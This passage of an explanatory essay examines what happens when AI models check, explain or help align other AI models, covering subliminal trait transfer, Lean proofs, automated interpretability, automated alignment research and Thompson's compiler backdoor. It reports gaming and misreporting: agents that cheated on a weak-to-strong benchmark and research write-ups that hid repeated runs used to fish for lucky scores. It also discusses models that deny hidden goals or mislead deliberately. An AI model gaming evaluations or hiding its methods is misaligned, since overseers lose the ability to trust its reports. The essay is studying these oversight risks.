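Two models may share errors because they started from the same base model, or because a developer trained one on the other's output. Training on another model's output can pass on traits that aren't apparent in the text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a teacher model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model on this data, which contained only numbers, and the student came to prefer owls too. According to the version published in Nature, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, this happened even when the researchers had removed references to the trait, and students also picked up broadly misaligned behaviour this way.

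Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises one proposal, that a model's weights can link unrelated tokens, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. A student that learns to write "087" more often would then also become more likely to write "owl", provided its weights contain the same link. This would explain why Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student shared a base model.

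Later experiments found more conditions under which it disappears. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, worked with open models and a cheap training method called LoRA. This method leaves a model's original weights $W_0$ alone and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to them:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

The rank $r$ limits how complicated the addition can be, and $\alpha$ sets its size. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, faded at very low and very high ones, and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights in the ordinary way. It also depended on the prompt. A Qwen model originally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers in the favourite-animal test. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same standing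 instructions as the training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers left them out. The researchers found no effect in Llama 3.1.

Nief and colleagues call the phenomenon an artefact of LoRA, which fits their results well. That explanation is less certain for the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning service. The effect may not always require a shared base model. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites an experiment by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which ordinary text, rather than numbers, carried a trait between models with different architectures.

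Subliminal learning is a reason for anyone choosing a checker to ask which base model the checker came from and what its developer trained it on. But it is weak evidence that related models share serious faults, because the effect is fragile and most of the traits studied were simple, such as a favourite animal or tree. Most shared errors probably have more ordinary sources, such as the same mistaken web pages in both models' training data.

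### A checker with a different kind of mind

Proof checkers give the strongest reason to trust an opaque model's work. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models can write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules. People wrote the kernel and can read and understand it. It wasn't trained on web text, so it can't have picked up the model's misconceptions, and it rejects invalid proofs however persuasive they are.

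The kernel is also far more reliable than any model, which protects users even if its rare failures coincide with the model's. The two can't fail together more often than the kernel fails, so if the kernel accepted one invalid proof in a million, at most one in a million would get through, however correlated their errors were. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the equations of fluid flow that could be checked without understanding how the model had found it. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness".

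A month later, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns logical formulas with $n$ variables, each of which can be true or false. A computer can find out whether any combination of values makes a formula true by trying all $2^n$ of them. As Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, the hypothesis was that every method needs at least about $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $c$ above zero. For any such $c$, the model's algorithm needs fewer steps than that once $n is large enough. OpenAI published the proof in a manuscript and in Lean.

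Lean checks that a proof supports its formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they think it does, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* If a careless definition of running time counted a whole search through $2^n$ combinations as one step, Lean would accept a proof that the problem can be solved in one step. The theorem would be true under that definition but useless for judging how long the search actually takes.

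Stefan Szeider of TU Wien made this check the day after the announcement and reported in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker limit on running time than the manuscript's. The weaker limit is still less than exponential, so it is enough to refute the hypothesis. Szeider also worked out that the algorithm just tries every combination on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which the manuscript doesn't mention. No computer could store an input large enough for the algorithm to do better. The result changes the theory of computation, but even a valid proof of it wouldn't give a company faster software.

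OpenAI seems to accept that verification and understanding are separate jobs. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company describes its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and says it asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

Checking that a theorem was translated correctly into Lean can take much less reading than checking its proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release in which readers have twelve formal statements to check instead of 249 pages. But the release listed its review status as "agent-reviewed". If one model translates a theorem into Lean and a related model approves the translation, both may make the same error at the one step that the kernel can't check.

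The same limit applies to software. At the billing company, someone could have proved that no refund exceeds what the customer paid, but the program obeyed that rule even when its refunds were too small. A proof would have helped only if someone had specified that the refund must equal the payment.

### Tests, other models and people

A software test has some of the kernel's independence. An ordinary program runs the code and compares the result with an expected one, so faulty code can't pass just because it is well written. But if the agent that wrote the refund code also writes its tests, it may put the same misunderstanding into the code and the expected results, and the faulty code will pass. Records of what customers paid would be a better source of expected results, because the agent had no part in producing them. Even a good test covers only the cases that somebody thought to include.

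A checker from another model family is worth using because it costs little more than a second copy of the first model. But evidence from Kim and colleagues suggests that it removes only a small part of the overlap in errors, so it makes most sense as an addition to tests and human review. Before replacing its reviewers with a second model, a company would need to know how strongly the two models' errors are correlated.

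People learn from experience as well as text, so their errors probably overlap less with a model's than another model's would. People also differ more from each other. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. This suggests that a second human reviewer adds more than a second model does, although the work didn't measure errors. In May 2026, before releases with Lean certificates became common, OpenAI sent a model's solution of a geometry problem to independent mathematicians, who checked it and wrote a 19-page companion paper. One of them, Thomas Bloom, wrote that people still had a vital role in digesting and improving the proof, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*.

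Reviewers can lose this independence by starting with the model's explanation of its work. A programmer who reads an agent's explanation of a change first is likely to focus on what it mentions. The accountant who noticed the wrong refunds had read no explanation and knew from the payment records what each customer should get back. Reviewers can do the same by working out what a correct result would be before they look at the model's.

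A company can also estimate the correlation between its own writer and checker. Suppose people carefully examine 1,000 of the writer's answers and find 100 errors, 40 of which the checker had passed. If the checker also fails on 10% of cases overall, then

$$\rho=\frac{0.04-0.01}{0.1\times0.9}\approx0.33.$$

The estimate leaves out any errors that the people missed, and the checker is more likely to have missed those too.

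## Using AI models to explain and align AI models

A company can have people examine 1,000 of an agent's answers to find out what its checker missed, but a large model has too many components for people to examine them all. One person spending five minutes on each of the 30 million features that Anthropic used to trace Claude 3.5 Haiku would need about 1,250 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore use AI models to produce and test explanations of AI models' internals, an approach called automated interpretability. Some laboratories also want AI to do much of the research on keeping AI safe.

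### Labels written by another model

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, a much older model. GPT-4 read passages with the neuron's activation marked beside each word and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to. A model then read only the description and some text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each word. Finally, a program compared the predictions with the real activations. If $a_i$ is the real activation on word $i$ and $s_i$ is the prediction, their correlation is

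$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}},$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are the averages. Suppose a neuron responds to cities in Texas, but GPT-4 describes it as responding to American cities. On the words "from Dallas to Oakland", the real activations might be 0, 10, 0 and 0, and the predictions 0, 10, 0 and 10. The score is then 0.58. A description that mentioned Texas would score 1.

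Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, got a description that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, that people wrote better ones than GPT-4 did, and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. The method also worked worse on larger models.

Even a high score leaves a lot unexplained. One neuron might respond to full stops to help predict a capital letter, and another to help count sentences. "Responds to full stops" describes both equally well. The high scores also reflected the passages on which a neuron was most active, so a description could fail on other text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked whether neurons were active on all texts about the concept in their description and on no others. Even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates.

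The method has since become much cheaper. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 by earlier methods. The labels have improved too. In Goodfire's November 2026 study, a model given only an AI-written description of a neuron could usually pick out the text that activated the neuron. According to Barez and colleagues, newer systems explain circuits as well as their parts.

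Even if the same model writes and tests a description, the scoring is somewhat independent because the model has to predict real activations, which it can't influence. But a vague description such as "formal tone" might mean the same thing to two similar models and something else to a person, so it could score well and still mislead readers.

### Models that put activations into words

A label describes what a neuron responds to in general, while an activation oracle answers questions about what a model is processing at a particular moment. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one by training a copy of the model they wanted to study. The copy's prompt contained a question in plain English and some placeholder tokens. At the placeholders' positions, they added activations from the original model to the copy's own. They trained the copy on questions with known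 answers, such as whether a text was positive or which words came next.

The researchers then tested whether oracles could uncover information that a model had learned but did not reveal. One model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The researchers gave an oracle activations from the start of the model's reply and asked it for the secret word. Oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four such auditing tasks, even though they had been trained only on the original model, before it learned any secrets.

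But an oracle is itself a capable language model, so it may infer things that the model under study has not. In an example from Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a model has noticed several details about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle could draw that conclusion from the same details and attribute it to the model. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found a similar problem in practice. When researchers asked about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle's answers drew mostly on its own knowledge. Oracles also couldn't identify what confused a model when a logic puzzle lacked key information. They did better on narrower tasks, such as detecting steering before its effect showed in the model's text.

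A later method has a check built in. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training one copy of Claude to turn a list of activations $h$ into a paragraph of text, and a second copy to rebuild the activations from the text alone. The closer the rebuilt version $h'$ is to the original, the better the text has preserved what was there. Researchers measure this as a share of the variance:

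$$1-\frac{\sum |h-h'|^2}{\sum |h-\bar h|^2}.$$

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an autoencoder that Anthropic trained explains 75% of the variance, and that a smaller-scale attempt with a Qwen model explains 70%. The missing quarter could still be important, because the J-space contains at most a tenth of the variance but had most of the effect in several experiments.

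Accurate reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that every sentence is true. In one case the text mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in what the model had read. Anyone can catch that mistake by checking the original passage, but mistakes about the model's reasoning are much harder to detect. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes rather than relying on single statements, and tries to confirm them by other methods.

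The method can reveal things that other tools miss. Anthropic tried it in the earlier auditing test, in which a model put chocolate in recipes because of a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, an auditor using the method identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% using other interpretability tools.

### Agents that run their own experiments

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system in which AI agents run experiments to investigate models' odd behaviour. The system collects 30 responses to each prompt, and a model flags anything unexpected. An agent then changes the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs. In one case, Google's Gemma kept making a mistake in a function for random numbers, apparently because its parameter names were misleading. The agent could test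 this by changing the names.

The agent also writes an explanation, which a separate judge scores. Karvonen and colleagues don't treat these explanations as established, since many probably leave out important details or are partly wrong. They rely instead on the measured results, which depend on what the model did, not on the agent's opinion of it.

They used those results to test whether tools that read activations help predict a model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.8 had to estimate whether a change to a prompt would change the response. In some trials it had only the transcript, and in others it could also take up to five readings from an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved its predictions. The readings usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other.

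The result matters because Anthropic cites such readings in its models' safety documents. The researchers now advise treating causal claims based on these readings as only suggestive. They also point out that most of the behaviours in the test were simple and that the transcript often already contained the relevant information. The tools may be more useful when a model has information that doesn't appear in its text, as in the test with the hidden motive.

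### Asking a model about itself

Asking a model to explain itself is the easiest way to get an explanation, but an unreliable one, as Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59 shows. Training can improve such reports. Anthropic has developed "introspection adapters", which train a model to report behaviours that it learned during fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers. Both models improved at this, even on a test with planted hints, which their training had not included.

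Barez and colleagues list ways self-reports still go wrong. A model may give a plausible story based on how people explain their reasoning, contradict itself when a question is reworded, or be far too confident. It could also mislead people deliberately.

Researchers can check a model's report about itself if the report makes a definite claim. If the report is that a hint influenced the model's answer, they can remove the hint and see whether the answer changes. They can also ask the same question in different words, or use a probe to look for the information the model reportedly used.

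These checks don't work when a model reports having no hidden goal, because that answer doesn't identify anything to remove. A model without a hidden goal would give that answer, but so would a model that can't detect its own goal or one that has learned to deny it. For this reason, Barez and colleagues conclude that self-reports alone can't establish that something is absent. Tools that read activations have a similar weakness. An oracle answers only the questions people think to ask, and the natural language autoencoders failed to reveal the planted motive in at least 85% of attempts.

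### Handing alignment research to AI

OpenAI presented its work on neurons as part of a larger plan to "automate the alignment research work itself". It argued that this approach would keep up with AI development, since better models would give better explanations. Three years later, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that alignment progress "is bottlenecked by human researchers", who have more promising ideas than time to pursue them.

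According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026, companies use AI agents to write code, carry out experiments and, in some projects, propose ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge the results.

Wen and colleagues tested the idea on a problem with a clear score. Researchers train a strong model on answers from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the gap between the two models that the strong model recovers:

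$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{result}-\text{weak model}}{\text{best possible}-\text{weak model}}.$$

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two people reached a score of 0.23 after seven days, and that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. If the weak model got 50% of questions right and the best possible result was 80%, these scores would correspond to about 57% and 79%.

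The success didn't fully carry over to other settings. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, but made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Some agents also tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model and had the strong one choose that answer. The researchers caught this and disqualified the entry.

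In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested agents on known problems such as deception and flattery. Their best methods could outperform ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The comparison favours the agents, because they improved their methods over many rounds of testing while each person contributed a one-shot idea. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

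### The trouble with results that people cannot judge

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this plan could fail even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone, because some research tasks have no clear standard of success and people are bad at judging the results. Examples include deciding how much a good score on an honesty test reveals about a more powerful model, and combining many pieces of evidence that share the same assumptions.

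Training agents to win human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents also make mistakes that a reviewer might not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. In most sciences, later failures expose earlier mistakes, but in alignment research that failure could be the release of a dangerous model.

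The August study addresses this in its own experiments by using a benchmark, rather than a person's judgment, to test whether a fix works. That removes some human error, but people still have to choose the benchmark and decide whether a model that does well on it is safe. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about these judgments.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks that much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual work is harder to evaluate because people can do little except think about it. He suggests automating the experimental work first and using it to test and improve the automation of the rest. People can also examine how an AI system produces its results. Starting with experiments seems sensible, provided that people don't treat every experiment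 as easy to judge. Someone still has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what the model did.

### What experts found when they checked

Two evaluations from 2026 gave agents research problems whose answers were hard to find. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published but the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours. Sol's method achieved 15% of the published method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement.

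Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances of a lucky score. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 noted during its work that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves. They also tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Neither matched the published method's results, though both had probably seen the method in training.

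In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computing credits. They did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those of the original authors, but soon dropped the most ambitious ones based on results from small or artificial datasets. The authors reviewed the resulting papers as they would conference submissions, scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both.

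The agents had also asked AI reviewers for feedback over dozens of rounds. The reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the problems that the authors later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. A run with a different model on one of the papers had nearly all the same problems.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The experts did notice the faults, so the two evaluations don't confirm the worst fear of Bowkis and colleagues. But these experts were unusually well placed to do so. The original authors had spent months on the same questions, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. A company that automates research to save its experts' time would be reluctant to have them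 spend that long checking the results.

### Errors that pass from one model to the next

Barez and colleagues warn that a model with a systematic error will repeat it in every explanation the error affects. Suppose fifty people share the labelling of features, and one mistakes sarcasm for sincerity. The error affects about a fiftieth of the labels, and the others will probably notice the inconsistency. If one model writes all the labels, it can make the same error throughout, and the labels will look consistent. Automation also removes people who might have doubted a result, and its polished reports may lead the remaining staff to trust it too much.

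Another risk is a feedback loop in which developers use automated interpretability to improve a model that later does the interpreting. Suppose a model labels a feature "formal writing" when the feature responds to signs that a model is being tested. Developers search the labels for awareness of being tested and don't find it, so they trust their test results and train the next model the same way. That model learns from the old labels, and when it takes over the labelling, it repeats the mistake. The two models' agreement then looks like evidence that the label is correct. Barez and colleagues present such loops as a possibility, and add that interpretability scores could rise without anyone understanding the models better.

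Alignment research could form a longer chain. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise, each generation of agents helps to show that the next one is safe. Imagine ten successive hand-offs, each of which preserves 95% of what matters, such as the developers' intentions and the warnings attached to earlier results. If nothing outside the chain corrects the losses, the share left at the end is

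$$0.95^{10}\approx0.60.$$

The 95% is an invented figure, and the result depends heavily on how the losses occur:

| Across ten hand-offs | Share left |
|---|---|
| Each preserves 95%, with no correction | 60% |
| Each preserves 99%, with no correction | 90% |
| Each preserves 95%, and people then restore a fifth of everything missing | 84% |
| Every hand-off would lose the same 5% | 95% |
| The first preserves 95%, and each later one preserves a percentage point less | 37% |

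A modest amount of outside correction makes a large difference because it can recover old losses as well as new ones. In the third case, the share would never fall below 83%, however long the chain. Developers could also limit the accumulation of losses by training every generation from the same written goals rather than from its predecessor's interpretation of them.

A real chain could do worse if a model that has lost something important is also worse at passing on the rest. A single percentage also doesn't show what was lost. If the missing 5% includes the instruction to report failed experiments, later generations may never detect that anything has gone wrong.

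### Keeping people in the process

To limit these risks, Barez and colleagues propose that people define what counts as a good explanation, AI applies the definition at scale, and people audit the results. As a first safeguard, experts would review a random sample of the explanations, for example 5%, without knowing which ones the automated checks have flagged, so that the flags don't influence their judgment.

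For the 30 million features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, a 5% sample would contain 1.5 million explanations. At five minutes each, one person would need more than sixty years of full-time work to review them. A much smaller sample is enough to estimate the overall error rate. If 10% of the explanations are wrong, a random sample of 1,000 will usually give an estimate between 8% and 12%, regardless of how many explanations there are in total.

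Random samples are much worse at finding rare errors. If 30 dangerous features had harmless-sounding labels, the full 5% sample would have a 21% chance of missing all of them, and a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly miss them all. Barez and colleagues also want the system to alert people when it finds something relevant to safety, but a mislabeled feature might not trigger an alert.

One recommendation is to generate explanations several times, including with different models, and review any that disagree. This should catch unstable explanations but is less likely to catch errors that the models share. Tests that change a model's activations are more valuable, because the result depends on how the model responds rather than on whether another model rates the explanation as convincing. But these tests only cover the explanations that someone selects, and an explanation can pass a narrow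 test and still be incomplete.

Other safeguards measure how often the system is wrong. Auditors can test it on features that people already understand, or on features built to fool it. As with planted faults, the resulting error rates may understate how often the system is wrong about unfamiliar features, where people most need help.

Under the last set of proposals, regulators would treat an automated explanation as a hypothesis until it passed a human or causal check. They would also repeat the assessment whenever developers fine-tuned the model or changed the system that explains it. This rule is sound but would be expensive to follow, since developers replace their models every few months.

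## Whether the risk is distinct and whether it is growing

Human checks are expensive wherever AI tools are in use, so companies are tempted to let the tools check each other. Written out in full, the worry about this arrangement has five premises:

1. Developers cannot fully explain why their models behave as they do.
2. Using the models causes faults.
3. At present volumes, only AI can find and repair most of those faults.
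4. The models that make the repairs share errors with the models that caused the faults.
5. People become less able to check the repairs or take over the work.

The conclusion is that undetected faults accumulate and that ending the arrangement becomes costlier.

### Which premises hold and which matter

No leading developer disputes that its models are partly unexplained. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), opens with a section headed "Intellect we don't fully understand". Using models clearly causes faults, as using any tool does, but nobody has good figures on whether AI-written software contains more faults than the software people would have written in its place.

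The claim that only AI can do most of the repairs is weaker than it sounds, because software companies choose how much work they produce. They can slow down until their reviewers catch up, and the claim holds only for those that have decided not to. In other cases, people have had little choice but to rely on AI. When METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, it had so much evidence to go through that its staff had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents", as VandeHei and Allen reported.

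Models share errors, though the best evidence comes from multiple-choice questions rather than from agents that write software. Studies have mixed results on whether experts lose skills, but they show more clearly that people often don't learn how AI-written code works.

The conclusion doesn't need all five premises. Faults could accumulate even if developers understood their models perfectly, because a checker would still miss whatever it doesn't look for. Shared errors aren't necessary either, since an independent checker also misses some faults, but they increase the number that get through. Ending the arrangement could become harder even if nobody lost any skill, because there would be more unread code to learn.

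The argument does need people to leave most of the checking to AI. It also needs a premise that isn't on the list, that undetected faults arrive faster than they come to light in other ways. Customers complain, accountants notice odd totals, and companies throw old code away. Suppose $n$ undetected faults enter a company's software each month, and a share $d$ of those already there comes to light or disappears. The number of undetected faults, $S$, then follows

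$$S_{t+1}=(1-d)\,S_t+n$$

and levels off at $n/d$. With 20 new faults a month and 5% of the old ones coming to light, it stops rising at 400.

For the number to keep rising, $n$ has to keep growing or $d$ has to keep shrinking. If the company triples its output and its fault rate stays the same, the limit rises to 1,200. If it still adds 20 faults a month, but its staff know the software less well and only 2% of the faults are found each month, the limit is 1,000. So the argument depends on how fast AI-written work is growing and on how much people still notice.

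### One mistake at four companies

Even if faults accumulate, the risk might be no different from that of relying on any other machine. Four hypothetical companies each charge $90 for a 30-day month. A customer who cancels after ten days should pay $30, but each company's billing tool counts one day too many and charges $33. The companies differ in whether people can read the tool and in who checks it.

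| | An accountant checks the bills by hand | A tool of the same kind checks the bills |
|---|---|---|
| **An ordinary program** | The accountant notices the extra $3, and a programmer finds the faulty line and corrects it. | The checking program uses the same faulty date routine and passes the bill. Anyone who reads the routine can find the mistake. |
| **A language model** | The accountant notices the extra $3. Nobody can find the cause in the weights, so the company moves the calculation into an ordinary program. | A related model makes the same mistake and passes the bill. Nobody can find the mistake by reading either model. |

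An ordinary program can repeat the mistake of the program it checks, and a language model can have an untraceable fault even when an accountant checks its work. Only the company that has one model check another has both problems. It can't expect the checking model to catch a mistake, or find the mistake by inspecting the model that made it. It also doesn't know how often it overcharges people, because its records contain only the errors that the checking model caught.

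That difference is real, but it comes from combining two familiar weaknesses and is easy to remove. An accountant who worked through a few dozen cancelled subscriptions would almost certainly find the extra day. The risk is distinct only as long as nobody does such a check.

Software that an agent has written is closer to the ordinary program with the faulty date routine, because the company can still pay someone to read it. It can't do that when a model needs repair. Lyu and colleagues note that when a software agent misbehaves, there may be no single faulty statement to correct, since the failure can come from the model, the software around it, a tool, or the way they interact.

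The same is true of oversight. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is typical to have one frontier AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. The distinct risk is therefore clearest when models monitor, explain or help train other models, while ordinary software is a milder case.

### A compiler that hides its own fault

Programmers have known a version of this problem since 1984, when Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described it in his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers can read the source code that goes into a compiler, but hardly anyone reads the machine instructions that come out. A compiler is also a program, and programmers commonly use its current version to translate the next one.

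Thompson explained how someone could exploit this. The attacker first changes the compiler so that it recognises the Unix login program and adds a secret password to it. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would see that change, so the attacker also makes the compiler recognise its own source code and add both tricks to any new compiler it produces. After translating the altered source code once, the attacker deletes both tricks from it. The source code is now clean, but a cautious programmer who rebuilds the compiler from it has to use the existing compiler, which adds both tricks again.

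David A. Wheeler published a practical answer in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). It requires a second compiler with a different origin. Call the suspect compiler $a$, its source code $s$ and the second compiler $t$, and write $t(s)$ for the program that $t$ produces from $s$. The programmer uses the second compiler to build a fresh copy of the first, then has that copy translate the source again:

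$$x=t(s),\qquad y=x(s).$$

If the suspect compiler contains no hidden trick, $x$ and $a$ both carry out the instructions in $s$. Their machine code differs because different compilers produced them, but they should give the same result when they translate the same source. The programmer compares $y$ with $a(s)$, bit by bit. If $a$ contains a trick that isn't in the source, $y$ and $a(s)$ won't match. The second compiler can have other faults, as long as it translates $s$ correctly and doesn't contain the same trick.

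Thompson's attack requires someone to plant the fault, but two language models can share an error that nobody planted, for instance because they learned from the same mistaken text. However, his compiler hides its fault every time, whereas related models miss only some of each other's mistakes.

Wheeler's method has no direct equivalent for language models. It works because source code determines what a compiler should produce, whereas no document determines what a language model should write. Developers who train a model twice from different random starting values get different weights, so a mismatch does not show that anything is wrong. They can compare the models' answers instead, but even models from different companies agree on many wrong answers. Wheeler's principle is still useful because it implies that a mediocre checker with a different origin can find faults that an excellent copy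 of the original would miss.

### Problems that more technology solved

An optimist might reply that every technology creates problems and that more technology usually solves them. Engineers added fuses after electric wiring caused house fires, and catalytic converters after cars polluted the air. People have often predicted that some machine would get out of control, and someone has usually found a fix.

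These examples don't quite fit, because the repair works on a different principle from the thing it repairs. A fuse melts when too much current flows through it, regardless of what the toaster's designer believed. Computer chips are a better example for the optimist. For decades, engineers have designed and tested new processors with software that runs on older ones, and the results are extremely reliable. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided numbers incorrectly, and he could confirm it because an older processor gave a different answer. So computers can help people find faults in computers, at least when the designs differ and people can check by arithmetic which answer is right.

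*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that the pattern will continue. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people with the more complicated work around them. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to decide which sum to do. AI systems can increasingly do both. If they become better than people at both, people can't move up to supervising the machine, as they did before.

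That hasn't happened yet. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems in November 2026, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. For now, the optimist can point out that people are still better at some of the judgments on which checking depends. History is a good reason to expect people to look for a remedy, but they may not find one before they come to depend on the loop.

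### More work for AI, and longer tasks

Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts lines that reach production and that it can attribute to Claude. Its leaders have estimated 90% or more, which includes scripts and experiments. The 80% figure may be too low, because the company can't attribute every line correctly and other software automatically generated some of the remaining code.

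The typical Anthropic engineer also added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. The figure is a better guide to how much code there is to check. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would now need eight hours to read the same share as carefully. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck, and an AI reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged.

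Anthropic's evidence on quality is encouraging but comes partly from Claude. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, but another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded. Staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than a year ago, which could mean that the work is better or that people check it less closely. Anthropic estimates that AI review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. It attributes the code containing those bugs to its engineers, so the estimate mostly concerns AI review of human code, and Claude might catch a smaller share of its own mistakes.

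The tasks that people hand over are also getting longer. METR measures this with a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, mostly in software, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, so whoever receives its work has to check whether it succeeded at a task that would have taken a skilled person more than three working days.

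Outside analysts have tested these numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take over each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Models could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one quite easily, so some of their early progress looked more impressive than it was. The recent rise began at about an hour, above that range, so this problem shouldn't affect it much.

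A more serious criticism is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. In another comparison, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's estimate and so implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

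The companies' figures may be too pessimistic, since real assignments can include some that nobody could complete, but the gap is too large to ignore. Models seem to be improving fastest on tasks where a computer can check the result, so a repair loop should get better at fixing faults that a test can detect. It may improve much less on faults like the billing company's refunds, where nobody had written down what a correct result was.

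### Less reasoning in view

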